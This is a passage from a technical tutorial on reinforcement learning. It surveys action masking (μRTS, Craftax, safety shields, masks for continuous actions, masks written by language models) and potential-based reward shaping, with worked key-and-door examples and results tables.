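The usual alternative to a mask is to let the agent attempt invalid actions and penalize it each time. Huang and Ontañón compared the two in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent had 200 steps to harvest resources and carry them back to its base, earning 1 for each harvest and 1 for each delivery. A total reward of 40 counted as solving the task. They trained the agent with PPO for 500,000 steps on maps of four sizes, with four runs per setting.

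An action in this game has eight parts, including the map cell of the unit that should act. Usually only two cells hold a unit the agent can command, so a random choice of cell is valid one time in 8 on a 4×4 map but one time in 288 on a 24×24 map. The mask removed invalid options for this choice and for the choice of which unit to attack, but the agent could still choose invalid options for the other parts.

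| Map | Best result with a penalty | Mask | Naive mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

Agents with a mask solved the task on every map, after 9% to 18% of training. The first column gives the best result from four penalties (0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per invalid action). No penalty produced a return above 1 on the three larger maps. A penalty of 1 was among the worst settings on every map, and Huang and Ontañón think this is because it discouraged exploration.

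Rare rewards explain only part of this failure. The agents with penalties took longer to find their first reward, but still did so within the first 3.5% of training. On the 10×10 and 16×16 maps, agents with a penalty above zero had learned to avoid invalid units almost entirely by the end of training, but they still harvested next to nothing. This is probably because an untrained agent receives penalties at almost every step and rewards hardly ever, so it soon settles for any action that avoids a penalty.

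Both groups of agents received the same information about the rules, one before choosing an action and the other after. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, object to penalties on more general grounds. In the problems they study, one attempt is enough to know for certain whether an action is valid in a given state. A penalty mixes this fact with a noisy reward, so the agent has to learn it gradually, as if it were uncertain.

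The μRTS result comes from one simple task and a short training run, so it doesn't show that penalties always fail. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the full game, not just harvest, and described masking as one of two essential additions to PPO. On a single map, their best agent beat every past competition program they tested it against, after about 60 hours of training on one machine.

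### Naive masking: choosing with the mask but updating without it

A programmer who applies the mask when the agent chooses an action can easily forget to apply it again when computing the update. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. The agent never takes an invalid action, so its behaviour looks correct, but the update is computed for the unmasked policy, which the agent did not follow.

In the four-action example, the three allowed actions earn the same reward, so there is nothing to learn and the correct masked updates average to zero. If the agent chooses with the mask but the program updates without it, each update raises each allowed action's logit by 0.083 on average and lowers the forbidden action's logit by 0.25, although the agent never tried that action.

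PPO reduces this drift by subtracting the critic's prediction from the return, but its ratio of new to old probabilities can also be wrong. If the program records the masked probability of 1/3 when the agent acts and later recomputes it as 1/4 without the mask, the ratio starts at 0.75, outside the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, even though the policy hasn't changed.

In μRTS, naive masking slowed training more than it reduced final performance. On the 16×16 map, agents needed 31% of the training to solve the task, compared with 11% under correct masking. On the 24×24 map, they needed 49%, compared with 18%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive policies, which measures how much each update changes the action probabilities, was also far higher than under any other method. Huang and Ontañón expect such abrupt changes to hurt performance on harder tasks. On the smallest map, however,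 naive masking gave the best results of any method, because the agents learned to cross the map and harvest more resources on the other side.

The remedy is to store the mask with each step of experience and apply it again in the update. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) does this for an agent that hands out items one by one under a fairness rule. The mask removes any recipient if giving them the item would break the rule. Both probabilities in the PPO ratio then refer to the same set of allowed recipients. Training a language model can require the same precaution, because many systems discard unlikely words before choosing the next one, which works as a mask. According to *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a summary of how the company DeepSeek trained one of its models, the training process keeps these masks so that the old and new policies choose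 from the same words.

### Why agents without a mask stop trying useful actions

The μRTS experiment showed that masks help but did not explain why unmasked training can go so badly. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) identify one reason. If an action is useless in the states the agent has seen, the agent becomes unlikely to choose it in new states, including those where it needs the action.

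In the key-and-door task, an untrained agent often tries to open the door without the key. The attempt wastes a step, so it does worse than picking up the key, and the update lowers the logit for opening the door. The change would affect only that state if every state had its own parameters, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all states. Because the room looks much the same whether the key is on the floor or in the agent's hand, the logit can fall in both cases. By the time the agent first holds the key, it may hardly ever try to open the door.

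Zabounidis and colleagues prove a limit on the action's probability in a state that the agent has not yet visited. Their proof needs two conditions to hold throughout training up to that point. In every visited state, the invalid action must be worse than the best valid one. The network's internal description of the new state must also overlap with its descriptions of the visited states, with more weight on states where the updates push the action down hardest. The action's probability in the new state is then at most

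e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the total amount by which the updates have lowered the action's logit in that state. The starting probability is 1/n. Because each update's changes to the logits sum to zero across all actions, the other logits rise on average as this one falls. The sum that divides the weights therefore never drops below its starting value, and the action's own weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−K). With four actions and a K of 3, the probability falls from 0.25 to at most 0.012.

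The bound is exponential in K, not in the number of updates. Each downward push is proportional to the probability the agent gives the invalid action in the states it visits, so the pushes weaken as the action becomes rare. An explicit penalty would strengthen the pushes by making the action look even worse, but the proof doesn't require one.

PPO's entropy bonus, which keeps the agent exploring, works against the suppression. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a minimum probability that the bonus guarantees, but it is tiny in practice, at e^(−10,000) with the settings they used for their two smaller networks and rewards of at most 1.

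They tested the prediction in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors, where only 12% to 19% of the actions are valid in a typical state. The "descend" action works only on a ladder, and only after the agent has killed eight monsters on that floor. Invalid actions do nothing, but without a mask, the agent's probability of choosing "descend" where it was valid still fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps and recovered only once the agent had reached ladders often enough to relearn the action's value. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

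The same thing happened in a corridor task from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon environments. Without a mask, the probability of opening a door next to the agent fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. The proof assumes that the network's internal features are fixed, but a real network changes them as it learns. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore measured how similar the features were between states where an action was valid and states where it was not. The correlations were mostly between 0.4 and 0.8, so the overlap that the proof requires was present.

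Suppression slowed these agents' learning more than it lowered their final scores. After a billion steps, the largest network scored 43.9 in Craftax without a mask and 45.6 with one. In a smaller version of the game, the unmasked agent scored slightly higher, 19.2 against 18.9. The μRTS agents trained for only 500,000 steps and may have had too little time to recover.

### What happens when the mask is missing after training

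A simulator can report exactly which actions are valid, but a physical robot often can't get this information, so an agent trained with a mask may have to act without it. In Huang and Ontañón's experiment, agents that had scored 40 with the mask scored between 17 and 34 without it. On the largest map, they spent about 150 steps, out of a maximum of 200, trying to select units that were not there. They still did far better than the agents trained with penalties.

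The Craftax score of Zabounidis and colleagues' agents fell from 45.6 to −0.9, the score of an agent that loses nine health points and achieves nothing. Two differences from μRTS may explain the larger drop. The Craftax mask covered every action, and wasted steps can be deadly in Craftax, while in the harvesting task they only slow the agent down.

Shared parameters also cause the opposite problem. With a mask, the key-and-door agent learns to open the door when it holds the key. This also raises the logit for opening the door when it has no key, and no update lowers it again because the agent never tries it. Once the mask is removed, the agent may push at the locked door until time runs out. Similarly, the Craftax agents trained only with a mask gave "descend" a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was impossible.

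Zabounidis and colleagues address this by adding a small output to the network for each action. While the true mask is still available, they use it to train each output to predict whether its action is valid. These outputs share the network's internal features with the policy, so the network has to learn to tell a room with a ladder from a room without one. After training, the agent masks every action whose predicted probability of being valid is 0.5 or less.

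Wrongly forbidding the agent's preferred action can ruin an episode, but the same mistake does no harm if the agent would never take the action. The training loss therefore weights each error in the predicted mask according to how much it would change the policy.

| Network | Trained without a mask | Trained with a mask: mask present | Trained with a mask: mask removed | Mask and validity prediction: true mask | Mask and validity prediction: predicted mask |
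|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 26.9 | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | −0.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid (largest) | 43.9 | 45.6 | −0.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Learning to predict which actions are valid prevented the collapse in all three networks. The agent scored 43.2 with the predicted mask and 48.8 with the true mask, a drop of about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2%, but they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the score of an agent trained without any mask. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which with 43 actions still means an error roughly every two or three steps if the errors are evenly spread.

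A designer who knows from the start that the mask will disappear could therefore train without one for a billion steps and get about the same result. Predicting validity is more attractive when training time is short, because the mask prevents the long period of suppression. The prediction also gives a list of supposedly valid actions that a person can inspect and correct.

This remedy needs the true mask during training, and computing it sometimes takes too much computation. Reboul and colleagues give the example of designing a building, where each action refines the design and checking whether the result is allowed may take extensive simulation. They study agents that learn the mask by trying actions. They make the strong assumption that an action's validity depends on a weighted sum of d known features and that each attempt reveals the exact sum. Under this assumption, an agent makes at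 most d mistakes if it never takes an action it could have known to be invalid.

The timing of those mistakes also matters. In their model, an invalid action ends the episode, so a mistake at the start loses the whole reward. In one of their examples, the agent can learn the same facts by trying actions at the end of a safe route, where it has little reward left to lose. An agent that always pursues the best outcome it still considers possible never takes that route, so it loses the reward of whole episodes when it makes mistakes.

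### Masks in Q-learning

Krasowski and colleagues describe how to mask actions in a deep Q-network, the version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Q-learning has no action probabilities to rescale, so the mask limits the agent's choices directly. The agent explores by choosing randomly among the allowed actions, and otherwise takes the allowed action with the highest estimated value. The learning update must also take its maximum over only the allowed next actions.

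A programmer who forgets this last change may not notice at first, because the agent still never takes a forbidden action. Suppose a mask stops the key-and-door agent from opening the door without the key. The agent never tries that action, so the action's estimated value stays at whatever the untrained network produced. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a deep Q-network receives no gradient for actions it does not select.

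If that leftover estimate is 1.2, an unmasked maximum will use it as the value of standing in the room without the key. Dropping the key leads to that state, so the update pulls the estimate for dropping it towards 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 instead of the correct 0.729. Opening the door with the key is worth only 0.9, so the agent learns to drop the key. Applying the mask to the maximum removes the error.

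*Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) argues that masked policy-gradient methods have a stronger guarantee of convergence than Q-learning because their updates change the policy smoothly. In Q-learning, a small change in the estimated values of two actions can abruptly switch which one the agent prefers.

Training without a mask may harm Q-learning less. The suppression proof covers only policies that turn logits into probabilities, where each update can further lower the logit of a useless action. A Q-learning agent's estimate for trying the door without the key stops falling once it reaches the correct value, 0.729. A shared network can still apply that estimate in the state where the agent holds the key, but the error is limited, and a few successful attempts at the door can correct it.

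## Masks built from rules of thumb, safety models and language models

The masks described so far mostly remove actions that would have no effect. A designer may also mask an action because it is unsafe, or because it is possible and safe but looks unwise. What the agent can lose from a mask depends on which of these reasons is behind it.

Removing an impossible action does not lower the best return, because the best policy doesn't need it. A rare exception is a task where waiting helps and the agent can wait only by trying an action that fails. Removing an unsafe action can lower the best return, since the quickest route may also be dangerous, and the designer accepts that loss for the sake of safety. Removing an action that the advisor considers unwise lowers the best return if the advisor is wrong in a state that the best policy visits, but not if it is wrong only in states that the best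 policy never reaches.

In the key-and-door task, a rule against dropping the key meets this condition, and the best return remains 0.81. A rule against picking things up doesn't meet it, and the best return falls to 0. At the start, the agent can then only try to drop a key it doesn't have, open the locked door or step onto a goal it can't reach. None of these actions changes anything, so the agent stays where it is until time runs out. More training can't fix this, because every policy earns 0, which gives the updates no basis for favouring one over another, and the agent never has the experience that would reveal the mistake. Syed's experiments with corrupted facts measure this kind of damage in practice.

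### Rules of thumb in operations research

Businesses often have good but imperfect rules for ordering stock or scheduling work. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, turned such rules into masks for three problems and trained agents with PPO. An agent that had to follow a rule exactly would have nothing to learn, so where actions have a natural order, as quantities do, the masks allow any action close to the one the rule gives, or any action at least as large.

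In a car factory's paint shop, the aim is to change colour as rarely as possible. Cars arrive in random order, and the agent can reorder them by storing them in the lanes of a buffer and retrieving them later. Some moves, such as retrieving a car that matches the current colour, are provably optimal whenever they are possible, so enforcing them does no harm. Stappert and colleagues also enforced one unproven rule, to store a car behind another of the same colour.

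With eight lanes of eight places, agents with all the masks caused about half as many colour changes as agents with none, but the masks made almost no difference with two lanes of two places. The improvement can't all be due to the unproven rule, because the unmasked agents also had to learn which moves were possible.

The second problem was to keep a building's electricity load below a limit of 1.24. The agent could switch off the air conditioning for 15 minutes at a time, but only three times a day, and it learned only at the end of the day whether it had succeeded. After a million training steps, agents without a mask succeeded on 0% of days. Agents with a mask that let them switch off the air conditioning only if the forecast load was at least 1.2 succeeded on 100% of days with perfect forecasts and on 34% to 85% with noisy ones. A threshold of 0.6 was too low to help.

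A likely reason for the failures is that an untrained agent uses its three chances to switch off too early. If it switches off half of the time, it uses them all in about six periods, or the first hour and a half of the day. The mask saves them for the peak. But the mask also supplies most of the solution, and Stappert and colleagues did not test the rule without a learning agent, so it is unclear how much the agent added.

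The third problem shows how a rule of thumb can limit an agent's performance. A shop pays 1 per period for each unit it stores and either 1 or 4 for each sale it loses by running out. Under the base-stock rule, the shop orders enough to bring its stock, including orders on their way, up to a fixed level. This rule becomes optimal as lost sales become very expensive, but it is not optimal when they are cheap. One mask allowed orders within 10 units of the rule's suggestion, and another allowed only orders at least as large as the suggestion. The table gives the average cost per period.

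| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Orders close to the rule | Orders at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

Both masks raised costs by up to 16% when lost sales were cheap and lowered them by 2% to 5% when lost sales were expensive. The mask that forbids smaller orders raised costs the most when lost sales were cheap, probably because a shop that loses little by running out should often order less than the rule suggests. Each figure comes from a single trained agent, so the smallest differences may be due to chance, but the direction of the effect was the same for both masks and both kinds of delivery.

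### Shields: masks with a safety guarantee

A safety mask often has to block actions well before the danger. A car heading for a cliff must slow down while it still has room to stop, so a mask that forbids only the last metre would act too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a mask that acts early enough, called a shield.

The designer supplies a safety specification, written in temporal logic, that defines what must never happen, and a simplified model of the environment. The model covers everything the real environment might do, but can leave out details that do not affect safety. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. It finds all the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, and the shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead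 to another of these states.

One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, 0 to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. A mask that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open, and the three-second rule would then keep it from closing in time to prevent the overflow.

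Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with a shield never violates the specification, even in its first training episode, whatever learning algorithm it uses. The agent always has at least one allowed action. The shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then produce a violation, whatever the agent did next.

These guarantees depend on the model. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could raise the level to 102. If the model is too conservative, the agent earns less return. For example, if the real inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, the agent could safely open the valve at 95 litres, but the shield would still block it. Alshiekh and colleagues see the need for a model as their method's main drawback, but argue that it is unavoidable because nobody can know which actions are safe without one. Carr, Junges and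 colleagues study agents that see only part of the state in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). Their shields also need at least a partial model.

With the shield, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with fewer actions, so an algorithm that normally converges to the best policy converges to the best policy that the shield allows. This holds only if the agent observes everything the shield stores, such as the time since the valve last moved.

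A shield can also work after the agent chooses, by replacing unsafe actions with safe ones. The program may then penalize the original choice or assign it the reward from the replacement. In either case, the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

In the experiments, agents with shields did at least as well as agents without them. A simulated car with a shield never crashed, while one without still crashed at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. The shields for the car, the water tank and two grid worlds each took two seconds or less to compute.

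### Masks for continuous actions

For a robot's motors, the allowed actions form a region rather than a list. The program has to compute this region in each state and map the network's output into it. Rescaling each motor's range separately, as in the earlier example with forces, is not always enough. On a drone with two rotors, the sum of the thrusts makes it climb and the difference makes it turn, so the safe thrust for one rotor depends on the other.

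Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed masks for any convex region, meaning one with no dents, holes or gaps, as long as the program can compute its centre and its edge. Their ray mask draws a line from the region's centre c through the network's chosen action a and moves the action towards the centre:

a′ = c + (distance to the edge of the allowed region / distance to the edge of the full range) × (a − c)

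The program measures both distances from c in the direction of a. For example, suppose forces can range from −1 to 1 but only 0.2 to 0.6 is currently safe, so c is 0.4. If the network outputs −0.3, the distances are 0.2 and 1.4, and the force is 0.4 + (0.2 / 1.4) × (−0.7) = 0.3. Every output leads to a different allowed action, and PPO can use its usual gradient for the network's original choice.

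Their generator mask describes the region as a sum of line segments and lets the network choose a position along each segment. Another method sets the probability of every disallowed action to zero, much like a hard mask on logits, but sampling from the remaining distribution was so slow that they could not test it fully on a walking robot. They compared agents using the two faster masks with an agent that had no mask and one whose disallowed actions the program replaced with random allowed ones, averaging the scores over ten training runs.

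| Task | No mask | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal behind an obstacle | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 |
| Steady a drone in two dimensions | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Steady a drone in three dimensions | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Walk on two legs within a power limit | 1.2 | 234.9 | 1,941.8 | 1,443.6 |

On the drone tasks, random replacement did about as well as the masks. The difference was largest in walking, where exceeding the power limit ended the episode. About 92% of possible actions exceed that limit, so the unmasked agent's episodes usually ended soon after they began. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, an agent without a mask scored 2,178, slightly more than the 1,942 scored with the ray mask, and only 0.05% of its actions would have met the limit. The limit may therefore reduce return somewhat, but scores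 varied by about 1,000 points, too much to be sure.

Computing the allowed region also slows training. With the ray or generator mask, training took two to three times as long on the two-dimensional drone task and 16 to 19 times as long on the obstacle task. A single convex region can't represent two separate sets of safe actions, such as when a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but can't go straight ahead.

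### Masks that models learn or write

A designer may know the rules of a task but not how to write a program that interprets the state. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) supply the rules and let the agent learn to recognise when they apply.

One of their tasks is Sudoku with pictures of handwritten digits. A neural network estimates which digit is in each cell, and a logical circuit excludes contradictory readings, such as two digits in one cell. The program takes the most likely reading and masks every move that would repeat a digit in a row or column. After each move, the agent receives only a label for whether the move broke a rule, and training uses this label to correct the network's reading.

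On 5-by-5 boards, 2.5% of this agent's training episodes contained a violation, compared with 100% for PPO without a mask and 53.7% for a method that learns a soft mask. The agent also earned a higher final reward than PPO (0.8 against −2.2). Violations were more common early in training, before the network could recognize the digits, so a learned mask like this one does not guarantee safety as a shield does.

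If the mask wrongly allows a move, the agent can try it and learn from the label that it breaks a rule. But a move that the mask wrongly forbids never gets its own label, so only labels for other moves that depend on the same reading can correct the mistake. The method does not correct wrong rules, a problem that Han and colleagues leave to future work.

A language model can write the rules as well. In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 divide tasks into steps, such as opening a room, picking up a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. For each step, the model wrote one formula to test whether the step is complete and another to test whether the agent is near the right object. It also chose one set of allowed actions for approaching the object and another for using it.

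A behaviour tree, a structure that checks conditions in a fixed order, combines these parts into a reward and a mask. At every moment, the tree finds the first unfinished step and allows only the actions for that step. The agent gets a bonus when a formula becomes true and a penalty when it becomes false again. If the agent drops the key, it gets the penalty, and the tree returns to the mask for picking up the key.

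Before training, the logic solver Z3 searches a model of the environment for situations where the formulas fail, and GPT-5 revises the faulty formulas. In one case, Z3 found that the formula for an open door became false when the agent stood in the doorway and hid the door from view, and GPT-5 corrected it. These checks cover the formulas but not the lists of allowed actions, so a mask that left out a necessary action could still pass.

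In the hardest task, agents with the rewards and masks succeeded at least 80% of the time, while those with only the rewards succeeded at most 70% of the time. In a task where a robot arm moves a block to one of two targets, the agents without masks sometimes did better. Potteiger and colleagues attribute this to the masks keeping the agent from finding a better solution, though the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. The masks made a larger difference when the team moved trained agents to a realistic drone simulator. With random disturbances, such as the agent dropping its key, agents trained with masks succeeded 94% of the time and those trained without them 45%.

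Another way to limit the damage from a language model's mistakes is to withdraw the mask during training. In *CAMEL*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) used an experimental version of Gemini 2.0, since surpassed by newer models, to write short programs that control simulated robots. While the mask applies, the agent can choose only actions within 0.3 of the program's output, on a scale from −1 to 1. The agent's network receives the limits of this range as an input, much as *VAM* lists the allowed chess moves in a prompt. The probability that the mask applies falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training.

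Before training starts, people also watch videos of five candidate programs for each robot and choose one. The score alone can mislead, because a one-legged robot earns 1,000 points just by standing still. The chosen programs scored only 225 to 408 points, compared with 3,200 to 5,200 for trained experts. Even so, the program for a four-legged robot helped the agent almost as much as a mask built from an expert's actions. The program for the one-legged robot helped less. The program for a two-legged robot could not make it walk, and the agent learned about as well as it did without a mask.

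Zhao and colleagues also tested the method with random guidance instead of a program. The agent's final score was still close to that of an agent trained without a mask. When the band stayed in place throughout training and the network did not receive the band's limits as input, the agent with random guidance failed to learn.

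## Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping leaves every action available and gives the agent extra reward for moves that the advisor favours. The risk is that the agent pursues the extra reward instead of the goal, for example by dropping the key and picking it up again to collect the same bonus twice. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of extra reward that removes this risk.

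The advisor gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays the gain back when it leaves.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

In an episode that runs through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

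[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these two cancel. The same happens to every later potential except the last one. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, an episode of T steps leaves only

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's policy does not affect the starting state, so it cannot change Φ(s₀). The other term shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, as long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. In a task with episodes, the designer removes that term by giving every final state a potential of 0. The extra rewards then change the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best.

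In the key-and-door task, suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 1 with the key in hand, 2 once the door is open and 0 at the goal. With γ at 0.9, the shortest solution earns these extra rewards:

| Action | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Open the door | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Step onto the goal | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1.62 |

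The last column sums to 0, so the return is still 0.81. An agent that picks up the key and drops it again receives 0.9 and then −1, which is discounted to −0.9. These two rewards also sum to 0, and the detour takes two extra steps.

The same cancellation works from any state onwards, where it leaves −Φ(s). Shaping therefore lowers all the action values in a state by the same amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

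When the agent has the key, the value of opening the door falls from 0.9 to −0.1 and the value of dropping the key falls from 0.729 to −0.271, so the gap between them is still 0.171. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the original paper, Klassen (2016) points out that this equation holds for every policy, not just the best one, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

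Ng and colleagues also proved that the form is necessary, in a limited sense. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may produce a worse policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment can still use other bonuses safely. In the key-and-door task, a bonus of 0.5 for opening the door does no harm because the door never closes again. If the agent could close it, an agent holding the key could earn up to 2.6 from then on by opening and closing the door repeatedly, compared with 1.4 for opening it once and stepping onto the goal.

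### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learning agents that go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards and starts every estimate at 0, while the other receives none and starts each estimate for state s at Φ(s). Their estimates for s always differ by Φ(s).

The proof is by induction. The difference is Φ(s) at the start. If it still holds before some update, the first agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

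r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the second in proportion to

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. Both agents therefore make the same correction, and the difference does not change. They also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, for example by taking the action with the highest estimate, with or without occasional random moves.

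The potential therefore changes the starting point of learning but not the end result. In the key-and-door task with a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for picking up the key rises to 0.45 the first time the agent does so. Without shaping, it stayed at zero until the third success. A designer who keeps the estimates in a table can get the same benefit by setting their starting values instead of changing the rewards. This is harder with a neural network, which does not store a separate estimate for each state. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns against assuming that shaping and setting starting values are still equivalent in that case.

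Poor starting values can slow an agent badly. Suppose a misinformed advisor gives the state without the key a potential of 1 and every other state 0. If the agent picks up the key on its first step, it receives −1, and its estimate for that action falls to −0.5. If the agent never explores at random, then the next time it is without the key, it will make 42 useless attempts at other actions before it tries to pick up the key again.

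The delay can be far worse in a large task. Wiewiora notes that an agent has to find the goal before it can learn the way there. If its estimates start too low, finding the goal for the first time can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. Estimates that start too high keep the agent trying new things, so in a deterministic environment the time is only polynomial. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which takes its potentials from a language model, likewise concludes that its guarantee covers only the final result and that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

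### Choosing the potential

Ng and colleagues suggested using the value of each state under the best policy as the potential. In the key-and-door task, these values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The reward plus the shaping term is then exactly 0 for every correct action and negative for every mistake, such as −0.171 for dropping the key, so the agent can recognise a mistake after a single step. Someone who already had these values wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate.

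Recorded behaviour is one source of estimates, but those estimates can be wrong. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, give the example of a robot walking down a hallway. Being stable has a value of 5.5 and being unstable 5.0, so a correct potential would give the robot a reward of 0.5 for regaining its balance. The demonstrators who produced the records could sense which step size would keep them stable, but the records omit this information. One demonstrator used it to choose the wrong step each time. A standard analysis of that demonstrator's data gives values of −42 for being stable and −23 for being unstable, and the resulting potential would penalize the robot by 19 for regaining its balance.

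Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on each state's value by assuming that the actions the demonstrators did not take would have had the best possible outcome. They prove that, if the potential is good enough, shaping lowers the upper limit on the reward that an optimistically exploring learner loses during learning.

The size of the potentials matters as well as their order. The potentials 0, 1 and 2 rank the states correctly, but they are too large for a goal worth 1. Stepping onto the goal earns a shaped reward of 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent's first success lowers its estimate for that action to −0.5. An agent that never explores at random will then waste 18 steps at the open door before it steps onto the goal again. The best policy is still unchanged, because wasting a step has a true value of −1.1, below the −1 for stepping onto the goal, but the agent needs time to learn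 this.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how large the potentials may be. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an estimate only if the total reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. For a success to raise the estimate and any other ending to lower it, the potentials must satisfy

r − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < r_goal − (1 − γ)Q₀

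where r is the reward for an ordinary step and r_goal the reward for reaching the goal. In the key-and-door task with estimates starting at 0, the potentials should lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the original ones by 0.4 is enough. The three correct actions then earn totals of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.2, and each looks good from the first attempt.

Rescaling cannot correct for a constant reward on every step, such as the −1 that many tasks use to encourage speed. To correct for it, Müller and Kudenko add the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final ones, which adds b to the reward on every step except the last. They set b to (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the agent's starting value estimate and r is the constant reward. On a grid where only the goal earned a reward, agents with starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1 found the best policy within 250,000 steps only when b had the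 formula's value. In Mountain Car, with a neural network and a reward of −1 per step, the formula's value of 1 gave the best policies.

The constant causes a problem at the end of the episode, because final states must keep a potential of 0. With γ at 0.95 and b at 1, it adds 20 to the reward for the last step, wherever the episode ends. On the grid with a reward of −1 per step, some agents learned very quickly, while others kept returning to a place where the time limit had once ended an episode.

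Potentials that rise smoothly can also penalize small steps towards the goal. If Φ is positive, a step forward produces a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. With γ at 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, any increase in potential smaller than about 0.005 produces a negative shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko therefore use potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal.

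### Potentials for actions

A potential over states rewards an action only through the state it leads to. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the advisor rate actions directly, by giving each pair of state and action its own potential. They propose two ways of turning these potentials into rewards. Look-ahead advice uses the agent's next action a′:

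F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Look-back advice uses the previous state and action, s₋ and a₋:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ

With look-ahead advice, the cancellation leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so an agent that takes the action with the highest shaped value can choose the wrong one. Suppose the advisor assigns a potential of 1 to opening the door with the key and 0 to every other action. The shaped value of opening the door is then 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, while that of dropping the key stays at 0.729, so the advice to open the door makes the agent drop the key.

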